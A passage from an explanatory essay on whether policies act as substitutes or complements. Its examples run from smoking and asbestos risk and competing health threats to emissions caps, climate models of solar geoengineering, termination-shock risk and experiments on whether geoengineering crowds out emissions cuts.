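The risk for smokers exposed to asbestos is between the roughly 1.5 percent expected if the two causes added and the roughly 5.8 percent expected if they multiplied. Assuming that smoking and asbestos cause the differences in risk between the groups, removing asbestos lowers the risk by 3.55 percentage points among smokers and 0.56 among non-smokers. Reducing smoking would therefore shrink the benefit of removing asbestos, so the two measures are substitutes in percentage points. They are complements in proportional terms, because removing asbestos cuts the risk by 79 percent among smokers and 84 percent among non-smokers.

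The terms for interaction can confuse readers who move between fields. Epidemiologists say that smoking and asbestos have a positive interaction on the additive scale, and sometimes call this synergy, because together they do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. The policies that remove them have a negative interaction, because once one cause is gone, it can no longer make the other worse. Synergy between two causes of harm is therefore a reason to expect their remedies to be substitutes.

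VanderWeele and Knol also report that whenever both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Readers who are told that two policies interact, but not on which scale, therefore learn almost nothing except that both policies have an effect. The scale also matters for the logistic curve, where each step of 2 multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4 from any starting point, so the two policies never interact on the odds scale.

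VanderWeele and Knol favor comparing risks in percentage points when deciding where limited resources should go. By that measure, a town that can clear asbestos from only some houses should start with those of smokers, even though asbestos raises nonsmokers' risk by a larger proportion. Their second example is factor V Leiden, a mutation that makes dangerous blood clots about seven times as likely. Oral contraceptives raise the risk of clots by roughly the same proportion whether or not a woman has the mutation, so they add about seven times as much risk for a woman who has it. A doctor who looked only at the proportions might wrongly conclude that the mutation doesn't matter to the choice of contraceptive.

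### Policies that must both succeed

In the valley with the siren and the road, people escape only if the siren sounds and the road is open. If each works half the time, independently, everyone escapes in 25 percent of floods. Making one of them fully reliable raises this to 50 percent, a gain of 25 percentage points. Making the other fully reliable as well raises it to 100 percent, a gain of 50 points. The policies are complements because each helps only when the other works.

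Two separate threats to the same people have the same structure, since people survive only if they avoid both. Suppose two unrelated threats each have a 20 percent chance of destroying a town. The town's chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Removing one threat raises this by 16 points to 80 percent, and then removing the other raises it by 20 points to 100 percent.

The whole-problem requirement is partly right here. A policy that removes one threat is worth less while another remains, because the remaining threat destroys some of the towns that the policy saves from the first. The larger the remaining threat, the less the policy is worth. Removing a 20 percent threat adds 20 percentage points to a town's chance of survival if nothing else threatens it, 18 points if another threat has a 10 percent chance of destroying the town, and only 2 points if that chance is 90 percent.

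So a person who dismisses a policy because it leaves another threat in place must also show that the other threat is nearly certain to strike. Barten's case against alignment work would need such a premise. If the two policies are complements, that also counts against using the dismissal to favor one and neglect the other, because progress on the second threat makes work on the first more worthwhile.

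Dow, Philipson and colleagues' *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* develops this argument in detail for health economics, starting from the observation that "an individual cannot die twice". Protecting a child against measles is therefore worth more if the child is unlikely to die of malaria. The vaccine and drugs in the West African trial, by contrast, both worked against malaria.

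The argument also applies to behavior. A family that expects a child to survive one disease has more reason to invest in protection against others, which is the opposite of crowding out. This claim about incentives goes beyond the arithmetic and needs its own evidence. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, conclude that health officials may seriously underestimate the benefit of a program against one disease if they count only deaths from that disease. An earlier paper, *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, looked for these incentive effects in data on vaccination against tetanus in newborns.

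#### When a catastrophe takes only part of the stake

The rule depends on the stake being something people can lose only once. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) reaches the opposite result for threats that each destroy part of a society's consumption. In its simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Society would have a quarter of its normal consumption if it averted neither, half if it averted one, and all if it averted both.

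The efforts to avert the two catastrophes are substitutes, although they look like complements when measured in consumption. Consumption is 1/4 with neither averted, 1/2 with one averted and 1 with both averted, so the second effort adds more than the first. But people who are already poor suffer more from losing a given amount. Martin and Pindyck use a standard formula in which the hardship at consumption C is 1/C. The first effort therefore reduces hardship from 4 to 2, and the second reduces it only from 2 to 1.

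Society would therefore give up 40 percent of its consumption, today and at the future date, to avert one catastrophe while the other remained a threat, but only 33 percent if the other did not exist. It would give up 60 percent to avert both, which is less than the 80 percent we get by adding the separate amounts. If averting each one cost 35 percent of consumption, either would be worth averting alone, but society would do best to avert only one. After paying for the first, it would be poorer today and better protected in the future, so the second would no longer be worth the price.

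The result depends on how steeply hardship rises as people get poorer. If people cared equally about equal percentage losses, each halving of what they have would be equally bad and the two efforts would not interact. If hardship rises more steeply than that, the efforts are substitutes, and if it rises less steeply, they are complements. This steepness does not matter for threats of extinction, because the second catastrophe could do no further harm after the first. Most disasters fall between economic loss and extinction. A pandemic and a war, for example, may each kill some people and impoverish the rest, so policies against them could be complements for the lives at stake and substitutes for the economic losses.

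### Emissions caps and policy mixes

Governments that want to cut emissions often combine a carbon price with subsidies, bans and standards. Whether these policies help each other depends heavily on how the government sets the price.

Under an emissions cap, a government issues a fixed number of allowances, and companies must hold one for every ton they emit. Suppose companies would emit 100 million tons with no policy. A cap alone would limit emissions to 80 million tons, and a subsidy for wind power alone would reduce them to 85 million. With both, emissions are still 80 million, because the wind farms reduce demand for allowances, the price falls, and other companies buy the spare allowances and emit more. The subsidy therefore doesn't reduce emissions any further as long as the cap binds. The cap alone removes 20 million tons, the subsidy alone 15 million, and the two together 20 million,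 so the interaction is −15 million.

Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another. A carbon tax doesn't have this effect because the tax rate stays the same when the wind farms open, so no other company gains a reason to emit more.

Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, give a formula that covers both cases and those in between. If one country's policy cuts its own emissions by a given amount at a fixed carbon price, the change in emissions across the system is that amount multiplied by (1 − L)(1 − W). L is leakage, the share of the cut that other countries in the system undo through trade at the same carbon price. W is the waterbed effect, which is 1 under a fixed cap and 0 under a tax.

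Leakage differs sharply between kinds of policy. A country that closes its coal plants may import electricity from a neighbor's coal plants, so L is positive. If L exceeds 1, the closure raises total emissions. A country that subsidizes wind power may import less electricity or export more, which also cuts the neighbor's emissions, so L is negative. If the waterbed effect is 0.5, a coal closure with leakage of 0.6 would reduce total emissions by only 20 percent of its local cut, while a wind subsidy with leakage of −0.4 would reduce them by 70 percent of its local cut.

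Since a 2018 reform, the European Union's carbon market has had a reserve that cancels allowances under certain conditions. This "punctures" the waterbed, in Perino and his coauthors' term, so that additional national policies can reduce total emissions. They call a policy complementary if it cuts emissions across the system by at least as much as at home, and they find that support for renewables can pass this test while coal closures and national carbon fees cannot. The four-number test instead compares what the subsidy achieves with the cap and without it. If leakage is the same in both cases, any waterbed effect above zero makes the cap and the subsidy substitutes, so a puncture weakens that relation but doesn't reverse it. A government could go further and lower the cap by one ton for every ton that a subsidy saves.

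#### What the record of policy mixes shows

Theory thus gives reasons to worry about combining climate policies, but the best-known evidence appears to favor it. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They started from changes in emissions, whereas studies of this kind usually start from a policy and estimate its effect. They searched statistically for sudden drops in a country's emissions from buildings, electricity, industry or transport, compared with similar countries and after allowing for income, population, weather and existing trends. They then checked which policies had come into force within about two years of each drop.

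They found 69 large drops in emissions, averaging 19.4 percent, and could match 63 of them to at least one policy. The matched drops totaled between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tons of carbon dioxide, and about 70 percent of them coincided with two or more policies. Most policy instruments coincided with larger drops in a mix than alone. In buildings, for instance, bans and phase-outs of fossil-fuel heating coincided with an average drop of about 32 percent in a mix and about 13 percent alone. Taxation was the main exception, with effects about as large alone as in a mix. In the electricity sector of developed countries, they found no case of a subsidy achieving a large drop alone.

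Stechemesser and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that bans, subsidies and standards need to be combined with another policy, most often a price. They have a plausible explanation, which is that a rule for new cars does not affect old ones, and people whose cars use less fuel may drive more. A fuel tax affects old cars too and discourages the extra driving. The OECD, which compiled the policy data, is less cautious. Its *What works* (2025) states as a general finding that policy mixes reduce emissions more effectively than stand-alone policies.

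That may well be true, but it doesn't make the policies complements, any more than it did for the malaria vaccine and drugs. For the bans on fossil-fuel heating, we have figures for the ban alone (13 percent) and the mix (32 percent), but not for what the other policies in those mixes would have achieved without the ban. In percentage points, the ban and the other policies are complements if that figure is below 19 percent and substitutes if it is above.

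The method could also make policies look more complementary than they are, because it can detect only drops above a minimum size, between 4.5 and 13 percent. Suppose a label and a subsidy each cut emissions by 5 percent, with no interaction, in a sector where the minimum is 8 percent. The method would detect the two together but neither alone. A policy that succeeds only in mixes could therefore just be weak. The share of drops that coincided with several policies is also hard to interpret, because the countries adopted or tightened an average of about 37 policies each, so many would fall close to another by chance. Stechemesser and her coauthors say they cannot rule out that one policy dominates a mix, or that some policy in it weakens the rest.

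Both lines of research cover Britain. From 2013 to 2020 the British government charged power companies £18 per ton of carbon dioxide on top of the price in the European carbon market. The search for sudden drops in emissions found them in British electricity in both 2015 and 2016, but the researchers point out that the charge was one of many policies, including support for renewables, stricter air pollution standards and the announcement that coal plants would close. Perino and his coauthors agree that the charge was very successful at cutting Britain's own emissions from power generation. But the European market had a fixed cap until the 2018 reform, so allowances that British power companies no longer needed could permit emissions in other countries or later years. We can't tell whether this happened from a drop in one country's emissions.

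## Emissions cuts and solar geoengineering when a planner chooses both

In the toy warming example, the same two climate policies could be substitutes or complements depending on the numbers. Economists estimate the actual values with integrated assessment models, which link a model of the world economy to a model of the climate. In these models, an imaginary planner chooses the policies that leave people best off over the coming centuries. Economists can therefore use them to estimate what each policy would be worth if someone made ideal decisions, but not to predict what governments and voters will do.

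### How the models join economy and climate

Such a model has three parts, according to *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026). One set of equations calculates the carbon in the air from emissions, and the warming from that carbon. A damage function calculates how much economic output is lost to warming. A cost function calculates the cost of cutting emissions below a baseline. The planner cuts emissions until cutting the last ton costs as much as the harm that ton would have done. The cost of cutting that last ton is the optimal carbon price, because a tax at that level would lead companies to make the same cuts.

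The best-known model of this kind is William Nordhaus's DICE. *Optimal Climate Policy in 3D* (Belaia, Moreno-Cruz and Keith, 2021) adapts a version in which yearly damage is 0.23 percent of world output multiplied by the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. Two degrees of warming reduces output by 0.9 percent, three degrees by 2.1 percent and four degrees by 3.7 percent. This is the same curve that made the policies substitutes in the toy example, so economists who use it have largely assumed that the policies are substitutes. Their calculations are more useful for estimating how strong this effect is and whether anything else in the model outweighs it.

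Models need separate equations for solar geoengineering because it does not simply reverse the effects of carbon dioxide. Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Ricke (2015), in *Climate Engineering Economics*, point out that it would tend to cool the tropics too much and the poles too little, and that using it to restore the average temperature would leave the world too dry. It could also delay the recovery of the ozone layer.

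Belaia and her coauthors use geometry to represent how imperfectly solar geoengineering offsets the effects of greenhouse gases. On a chart of temperature against rainfall, greenhouse gases push the climate along one arrow, and solar geoengineering pushes it back along another that is an angle θ away from exactly opposite. If solar geoengineering is g times as strong as the greenhouse effect, the remaining damage is 1 + g² − 2g cos θ times the original. At 30 degrees, their deliberately pessimistic case, even the best amount of solar geoengineering leaves a quarter of the damage. At 10 degrees, which fits the evidence on temperature better, it leaves about 3 percent.

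They also assume that reflecting sunlight costs 0.1 percent of world output, or about $130 billion a year, for each watt reflected per square meter of the Earth. (Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under four watts per square meter.) Of the $130 billion, about $25 billion pays for delivering the particles and $2 billion for monitoring. Another $55 billion accounts for deaths from air pollution as the particles sink to the ground, and the rest is an allowance for other side effects.

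*An Economic Anatomy of Optimal Climate Policy* (Moreno-Cruz, Wagner and Keith, 2018) also includes a separate term for damage caused by the carbon itself, which solar geoengineering cannot reduce.

### What the planner chooses

Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh (2017), in *Solar geoengineering, uncertainty, and the price of carbon*, found that solar geoengineering is a substitute for emissions cuts. When it is available, the planner cuts emissions by up to eight percentage points less, for example by 42 percent instead of 50 percent in a given year. The optimal carbon price is up to 15 percent lower. This price is the marginal value of emissions cuts in money, so its fall is direct evidence that the two policies are substitutes in the economist's sense.

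The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In an earlier version of the paper, Heutel, Moreno Cruz and Shayegh (2015) estimated the fall in the carbon price at 30 to 45 percent, depending on the assumed costs and benefits of solar geoengineering. In a March 2015 draft, they warned readers to treat the point estimates with caution because so much about feasibility and side effects was unknown.

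Moreno-Cruz and his coauthors call solar geoengineering an imperfect substitute for emissions cuts because it lowers the temperature without lowering the amount of carbon in the air or the ocean, so it does not address ocean acidification. In their equations, S is the carbon emitted so far, λ is the warming per unit of carbon, and κ and σ set how harmful warming and carbon are. Without solar geoengineering, one more unit of carbon does harm of (κλ² + σ)S. If the planner uses solar geoengineering to offset a share f of the warming, only the warming term shrinks, and the harm is ((1 − f)κλ² + σ)S.

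Only the harm from heat shrinks, while σ, which covers acidification, is the same in both expressions. As in the toy example, acidification keeps emissions cuts valuable, but their value still falls. In this model the planner therefore allows higher emissions once solar geoengineering is available, and temperatures still end up lower.

Belaia and her coauthors added a third policy, removing carbon dioxide from the air. The table gives their results for the pessimistic 30-degree case, with carbon removal available in both columns.

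| | Without solar geoengineering | With solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| Net emissions reach zero | 2100 | 2126 |
| Peak warming | 3.6°C | 1.5°C |
| Peak yearly damage, including side effects | 3.0% of world output | 1.9% |
| Peak yearly spending on cuts and removal | 1.5% of world output | 0.94% |

The planner starts solar geoengineering at once, alongside emissions cuts, and increases it until about the time net emissions reach zero. Large-scale carbon removal comes later and gradually lowers the amount of carbon in the air, which lets the planner phase out solar geoengineering. This order held under every set of assumptions Belaia and her coauthors tried. They contrast it with what they see as the usual preference in policy debates, which puts cuts first, removal second and solar geoengineering last, if at all.

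A planner who can also use solar geoengineering cuts emissions by 26 percent less in total between 2020 and 2050 than one who can only cut emissions. But solar geoengineering can bring a large benefit without greatly reducing other efforts. When the planner must keep warming below 2°C and can reflect at most one watt per square meter, solar geoengineering lowers the total cost of policy by 43 percent but reduces emissions cuts and carbon removal by only 14 percent.

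### What "not a substitute" rules out

In 1993, Nordhaus observed that geoengineering could lower the cost of emissions cuts by reducing the need for them. Official bodies seem to contradict this. *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction* (Clark, 2025) quotes a 2021 report by the US National Academies, which says that solar geoengineering "is not a substitute for mitigation" and does not make emissions cuts less urgent. The American Geophysical Union wrote in 2024 that nobody should present research on such technologies as an alternative to cutting emissions.

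Clark, a philosopher, argues that both sides can use the same words because they measure "substitution" from different baselines. Suppose it would be right to emit 2,000 billion more tons of carbon dioxide in total if solar geoengineering did not exist, and that the optimum with it is 2,600 billion. People who say that it should not substitute for cuts could mean any of three things:

| Solar geoengineering should not lead the world to… | If total emissions are 2,300 | If total emissions are 2,900 | If the world abandons cuts |
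|---|---|---|---|
| abandon emissions cuts | acceptable | acceptable | wrong |
| emit more than the optimum with the technology | acceptable | wrong | wrong |
| emit more than would be right without it | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Almost everyone accepts the first principle. Clark found one exception, a former government economist who wrote in 2007 that such technology would allow fossil fuel use to keep growing. Belaia and her coauthors accept the second, because they propose counting a reduction in cuts as moral hazard only if it is larger than the reduction under the optimal policy. Clark thinks that people outside economics usually have the third in mind. This is plausible, but it would take a survey to confirm. The third principle conflicts with the models because it rules out even the planner's choice.

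The statement about urgency is harder to reconcile with the models than the statement about substitutes, but it is compatible with them while actual emissions cuts fall well short of the optimum. Suppose governments are on course to cut emissions by 20 percent, while the optimum is 50 percent without solar geoengineering and 42 percent with it. Even with solar geoengineering, they should more than double their cuts. The next cut is still worth making, although solar geoengineering makes it somewhat less valuable, which could matter for the most expensive cuts.

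To show that the difference between the baselines is large, Clark estimates how much more carbon dioxide the planner would emit because solar geoengineering is available. In the results of Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh, peak carbon in the air rises from about 1,780 to 1,850 billion tons. The extra 70 billion tons of carbon correspond to 257 billion tons of carbon dioxide. Clark assumes that 45 percent of each ton emitted stays in the air, so the planner emits an extra 257 / 0.45, or about 570 billion tons. Clark rounds this to 600 billion, about 15 years of emissions at today's rate.

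If the two peaks are rounded to the nearest 10 billion tons, the true figure could be from about 490 to 650 billion tons. The estimate could also be too high, because oceans and plants absorb carbon less readily when there is a lot of it in the air. If 60 percent of each ton stayed in the air, the extra emissions would be about 430 billion tons. Any of these amounts is large compared with today's emissions, but the peak amount of carbon in the air rises by only about 4 percent.

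### Does delay trap later generations?

Clark accepts that a slower energy transition could bring large benefits. It would let companies use existing power plants for longer and give workers more time to change jobs. It might also help the poorest people, who benefit from cheap steel, concrete and shipping. So caring more about fairness than about total cost isn't enough reason to reject the models' conclusion. Clark notes that uncertainty isn't enough either, because the case for delay would return if research showed that the technology was safe.

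Clark's own objection is that if we use solar geoengineering as a reason to emit more, later generations will inherit more carbon and a cooling program that they cannot safely stop until they have removed the extra carbon. Clark compares this to opioid addiction, which is harmful partly because it takes over a person's life and partly because withdrawal is painful. Capturing 30 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air would take about 300 exajoules of energy, more than half of what the world uses now. At that rate, removing Clark's extra 600 billion tons would take 20 years and more energy than the world now uses in a decade.

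The modelers can reply that they have already counted these costs. In their results, peak yearly spending on cuts and removal is lower with solar geoengineering, even though the planner emits more. Belaia and her coauthors also found that peak carbon removal is lower. Higher emissions should eventually require more removal, but cooling lets the planner spread it over a longer time. Each later generation may therefore have an easier task, but more generations depend on the cooling program.

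Much of this response depends on how the planner weighs the welfare of people living at different times. By default, the planner discounts welfare by 1.5 percent for each year of delay, so the welfare of people living a century from now counts for less than a quarter as much as ours. When Belaia and her coauthors set this discount to zero, so that the planner treated generations equally, net emissions reached zero in 2094 with solar geoengineering in use, earlier than in the default case without it. The two policies may still be substitutes, since the planner with no discount might cut emissions even faster without solar geoengineering.

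Even with no discounting, the reply assumes that later generations carry out the plan. In these models, the planner never loses power through war or an election, and carbon removal always becomes affordable. Belaia and her coauthors call this planner a fiction. An article from the University of Cambridge compares the promise of later removal to a subprime mortgage, because both carry a high risk of default. Clark's objection is strongest as a warning that we would leave later generations with only one safe way out and no guarantee that it will work. It is weaker as a claim about cost alone, because the generations that inherit the carbon may also be richer and live in a cooler world.

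Clark suggests that modelers stop including solar geoengineering when they calculate the cheapest or best policy. That would remove the recommendation to delay, but it would also hide how the two policies affect each other. Adding the missing risk to the models seems better.

### Uncertainty and tipping points

Heutel and colleagues found that uncertainty about how strongly carbon warms the planet leads the planner to use more of both emissions cuts and solar geoengineering, while uncertainty about the harm from solar geoengineering leads the planner to use less of it. The first finding isn't evidence that the two policies are complements, because the use of substitutes can also rise together. For example, people buy more umbrellas and more raincoats in a wet year, even though owning one makes the other less useful.

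Two policies can be substitutes even if the best plan includes both, as it might with solar panels and energy efficiency. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2023) fed projections from 48 climate models into an economic model and concluded that combining emissions cuts with moderate solar geoengineering may be cost-effective. That conclusion alone doesn't show that the two policies are complements.

Solar geoengineering also makes it harder to learn how strongly carbon warms the planet. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues point out in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation* that when particles keep the temperature change close to zero, ordinary variation in the weather hides carbon's effect. In their model, some geoengineering is still optimal, but the best amount depends heavily on what the planner believes beforehand.

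In the toy example, a tipping point made the policies complements when avoiding it took both. Whether this can happen depends partly on when solar geoengineering is allowed. *Climate Tipping Points and Solar Geoengineering*, by Heutel, Moreno Cruz and Shayegh, compares three rules: a ban, use in advance as insurance, and use only after a tipping point has passed. The policies can be complements in this way under the insurance rule. Under the last rule, solar geoengineering can only make the aftermath of the tipping point less harmful, which gives the planner less reason to pay to avoid it.

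### If solar geoengineering might stop

The models described so far leave out the chance that the cooling suddenly ends. With that chance included, emissions cuts and solar geoengineering are weaker substitutes, because cuts protect the world if the cooling fails, but they are still substitutes. In the toy example, a unit of emissions cuts saved 5 without solar geoengineering and 3 with it. If there is an even chance that solar geoengineering stops, and the world then has the warming it would have had anyway, the cuts save 4 on average, which is more than 3 but still less than 5.

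Emissions cuts and solar geoengineering become complements only if stopping geoengineering leaves the world worse off than never starting it, and cuts reduce that extra harm. Suppose the shock of rapid warming does extra harm of 8 when the temperature returns to 3 degrees, but only 4 when cuts have limited it to 2. Cuts then prevent another 4 of harm half the time, or 2 on average. This brings the value of cuts to 6 with solar geoengineering, compared with 5 without it, so the policies are complements.

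*Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues, January 2026) suggests that this could happen. In its model, damage depends on how fast the planet warms as well as how much, and very rapid warming can trigger a catastrophe that costs 25 percent of world output at 3 degrees. Each year there is a fixed chance that solar geoengineering stops for good. A chance of 1 percent a year adds up to about 63 percent over a century.

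In this calculation, solar geoengineering holds the temperature to a moderate path. If the program were certain to continue, it would lower total damages from $868 trillion to $393 trillion in a world that never cut emissions. It would reduce damages by less in a world that began cutting in 2030, because there would be less warming to offset. With geoengineering in place, the temperature would be the same in both worlds, so early cuts would not reduce damages any further, though the calculation leaves out acidification. The two policies are therefore very strong substitutes when there is no risk that the program fails.

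The results change if the geoengineering program can fail. Earlier studies estimate that, after an uncontrolled stop, the warming it had masked would take five to eight years to return.

| When emissions cuts start | When solar geoengineering usually lowers expected damage |
|---|---|
| 2030 | the hidden warming takes at least 5 years to return |
| 2040 | it takes at least 8 to 10 years |
| 2050 | it takes more than 13 years |
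| Never | the yearly chance of failure is below about 0.5 percent, or up to 4.5 percent if the warming takes 20 years to return |

A solar geoengineering program with a 2 percent yearly chance of failure and a return time of seven years does more harm than good if the world never cuts emissions, but usually does more good than harm if cuts start in 2030. In this case, solar geoengineering is worth more with early cuts than without them, so the two policies are complements by the four-number test.

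This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the world with early cuts also needs a much smaller program. Estrada and his coauthors therefore also tried programs of a fixed size, varying the yearly chance of failure from 0 to 10 percent and the return time from 1 to 20 years. A program that cooled the planet by 2 degrees raised expected damage in 96 percent of these combinations if the world never cut emissions, and in 59 percent if it started cutting them in 2030. For a program of 0.3 degrees, the figures were 26 and 10 percent. These are shares of the cases they tried, not probabilities, but they also suggest that cuts make solar geoengineering more worthwhile.

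The study is much stronger evidence that the relation can reverse than that it will. Estrada and his coauthors describe their numbers as illustrative, since nobody has observed such a catastrophe. They fixed the emissions paths in advance instead of letting a planner choose them, and their path without cuts has very high emissions. They also assumed that nobody ever restarts a failed program. According to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, the dangerous warming would follow only if a large program stopped and did not restart within a year or two. The particles are cheap enough that several countries could afford to take over the program.

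Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Two have argued that fairly simple policies could keep the risk small. McKinnon replies in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* that their argument relies on "heroically optimistic assumptions" about cooperation and trust between countries. Estrada and his coauthors add that the world is most likely to turn to solar geoengineering after cooperation on emissions has failed, which is also when a program would be hardest to run safely. Gernot Wagner, who helped build the 2018 model, told New Scientist that the technology "is riskier than it looks at first glance" (Luhn, *Termination shock could make the cost of climate damage even higher*).

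*The Geoengineering Put* (Shue and Hartzmark, 2026) models a different pair of policies, solar geoengineering and carbon removal, and explicitly finds that they switch from substitutes to complements once the cooling might stop. Shue and Hartzmark explain why in *Cooling the planet on credit*, an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute. Cooling that is certain to last gives people less reason to pay for removing carbon, but if the cooling might stop, removal becomes more valuable because it reduces the hidden warming that could return.

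Emissions cuts can keep the hidden warming from growing but can't remove what has already built up, so we can't assume that Shue and Hartzmark's result carries over to cuts. The result does suggest that a planner who worries about sudden failure should give particular priority to developing carbon removal. In their model, however, the prospect of cheap cooling lowers the carbon price, which weakens the incentive to invent better carbon removal and delays the technology that the world would need to stop the cooling safely.

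## Whether the prospect of solar geoengineering weakens emissions cuts

In the economic models, an ideal planner who can use solar geoengineering cuts emissions somewhat less, and people end up better off. Real governments, companies and voters may also cut less once they expect the technology to work, but by a different amount and for different reasons.

Suppose, as before, that the optimal cut is 50 percent of emissions without solar geoengineering and 42 percent with it. Lowering the cut from 50 to 42 percent would be justified, but lowering it from 20 to 17 percent would move governments further from both optimal levels.

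Solar geoengineering needn't be harmful overall even if it causes an unjustified retreat from emissions cuts. *Defusing the mitigation obstruction argument against geoengineering and carbon dioxide removal* (kbog, 2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes crowding out whose harm is smaller than the benefit of the cooling from "pernicious" crowding out, whose harm is larger. Only pernicious crowding out would leave the world worse off than if nobody had thought of the technology.

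### "Moral hazard" and "mitigation deterrence"

This worry is usually called "moral hazard", the insurance term for the weaker incentive that insured owners have to prevent losses. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes how one legal scholar applies the term to the climate by comparing a government that researches solar geoengineering to the insurer and the public to the insured.

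The comparison with insurance is loose, because an insurer pays for losses that the owner could have prevented, whereas people who cut emissions less because they expect cooling will bear some of the consequences themselves. (It fits Clark's worry about later generations better.) In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Gernot Wagner and Christine Merk call "moral hazard" a misnomer for crowding out, which they consider "clearly real" but no excuse for avoiding research. Wagner's book *Geoengineering* points out that such a response can be partly rational. If seat belts make it safer to drive fast, and people value arriving sooner, some extra speed may be worthwhile.

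Other researchers prefer "mitigation deterrence", where mitigation means emissions cuts. *Beyond 'doing both'* (2026) uses it for the risk that the pursuit of carbon removal undermines and delays cuts. The term describes an outcome without specifying who caused it, so it covers both lobbying campaigns and voter complacency. SRM360 chose "mitigation displacement" because "deterrence" suggests a threat.

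### Experiments on the public

*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk et al., 2016) reports the first direct test, run in spring 2015. The researchers gave German internet users €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which cost €1 per 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Everyone first read about climate change. One group also read about solar geoengineering, including its risks, and another read extra material on climate change, to show whether any effect came just from reading more.

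People who had read about solar geoengineering bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 for those given the basic text and 4.22 for those given the longer one. These differences could easily be due to chance, but after adjusting for people's attitudes and backgrounds, Merk and her coauthors estimated that the information raised purchases by a statistically significant 0.77 offsets. The increase came mainly from people who thought the technology was largely ineffective or couldn't judge it. People who thought it was effective had the most reason to buy fewer offsets, but they didn't. Merk and her coauthors suggest that many participants saw solar geoengineering as a threat and bought offsets to make its use less likely.

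Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote on a carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 68.7 percent among those who had first read about solar geoengineering and 65.5 percent among the rest. The difference was not statistically significant until adjustment, which raised it to 3.5 points. Support rose from about 80 to 86 percent among people with egalitarian views and stayed at about 46 percent among people with hierarchical views. If the information alarmed people into supporting the tax, it did so mostly in groups that already favored it.

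Both adjusted results control for opinions measured after people read the texts, a weakness that Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*. If reading about solar geoengineering changes how effective someone thinks a carbon tax would be, comparing people with the same opinion of the tax can create a difference or hide one. Merk and her coauthors also excluded 604 of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly for finishing too fast.

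The two experiments are therefore weak evidence that solar geoengineering alarms people into cutting emissions more, but better evidence against the idea that it leads them to cut much less. Even without the adjustments, the margins of error include falls of at most about 3 percent in offsets and 1.5 percentage points in support for the tax.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo ran a stricter test with 2,284 American adults. To hide its purpose, they had everyone read about abortion, gene editing, and either solar geoengineering, ordinary ways to cut emissions, or racism. Participants could earn up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, then keep the money or give it to one of three charities, including one that works on climate change. They could also click links to real petitions.

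| | Read about solar geoengineering | Read about ordinary emissions cuts | Read about racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to reduce own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo found that the solar geoengineering text had no significant effect on any of these measures or on the size of donations. They conclude that any effect on the chance of donating is smaller than 5 percentage points. But 5 points is a large change when only about 15 percent of people donated. The 95 percent margin of error allows for a drop of nearly 3 points, which would be almost a fifth of the donors.

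Antoan and his coauthors gave 2,509 Americans either a balanced text about solar geoengineering, a text about the need to cut emissions, both or neither. None of the texts significantly changed average support for eight climate policies. But people who read about solar geoengineering became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts, and more worried that delay would force the world to use harmful, unproven technologies.

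In the largest experiment, Merk and Wagner tested messages about solar geoengineering and carbon removal on about 340,000 Facebook users. Compared with ordinary climate messages, these had little or no effect on support for a large American environmental group, except when the messenger or the wording was extreme. SRM360 reports that in an earlier experiment by Raimi and colleagues, support for emissions cuts fell only when the text called solar geoengineering a "great solution" that left little more to do. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo instead report that support fell under every wording, though the size and significance of the drop varied.

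#### Games with a shared disaster

Laboratory games, unlike surveys, can require people to decide what to do in light of what others might do. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) describes a game in which groups of players tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others, the "citizens", decided how much to contribute to ordinary prevention.

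The citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected contributions to fall and so avoided geoengineering, even though everyone would have been better off with it. Kline (2022), in *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering*, calls this "moral hazard anticipation". Unfounded fear of crowding out can therefore do harm. The fear might be less mistaken in another version of the game, which Andrews, Delton and Kline describe in *Climate Games*, because failed geoengineering in that version costs the citizens money and leaves them with the same disaster to prevent.

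Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Its availability generally led players to cut emissions more, but they cut significantly less as it became more effective and more certain. Players who stood to gain most from it tended to cut less, while those it might hurt cut more to limit its role.

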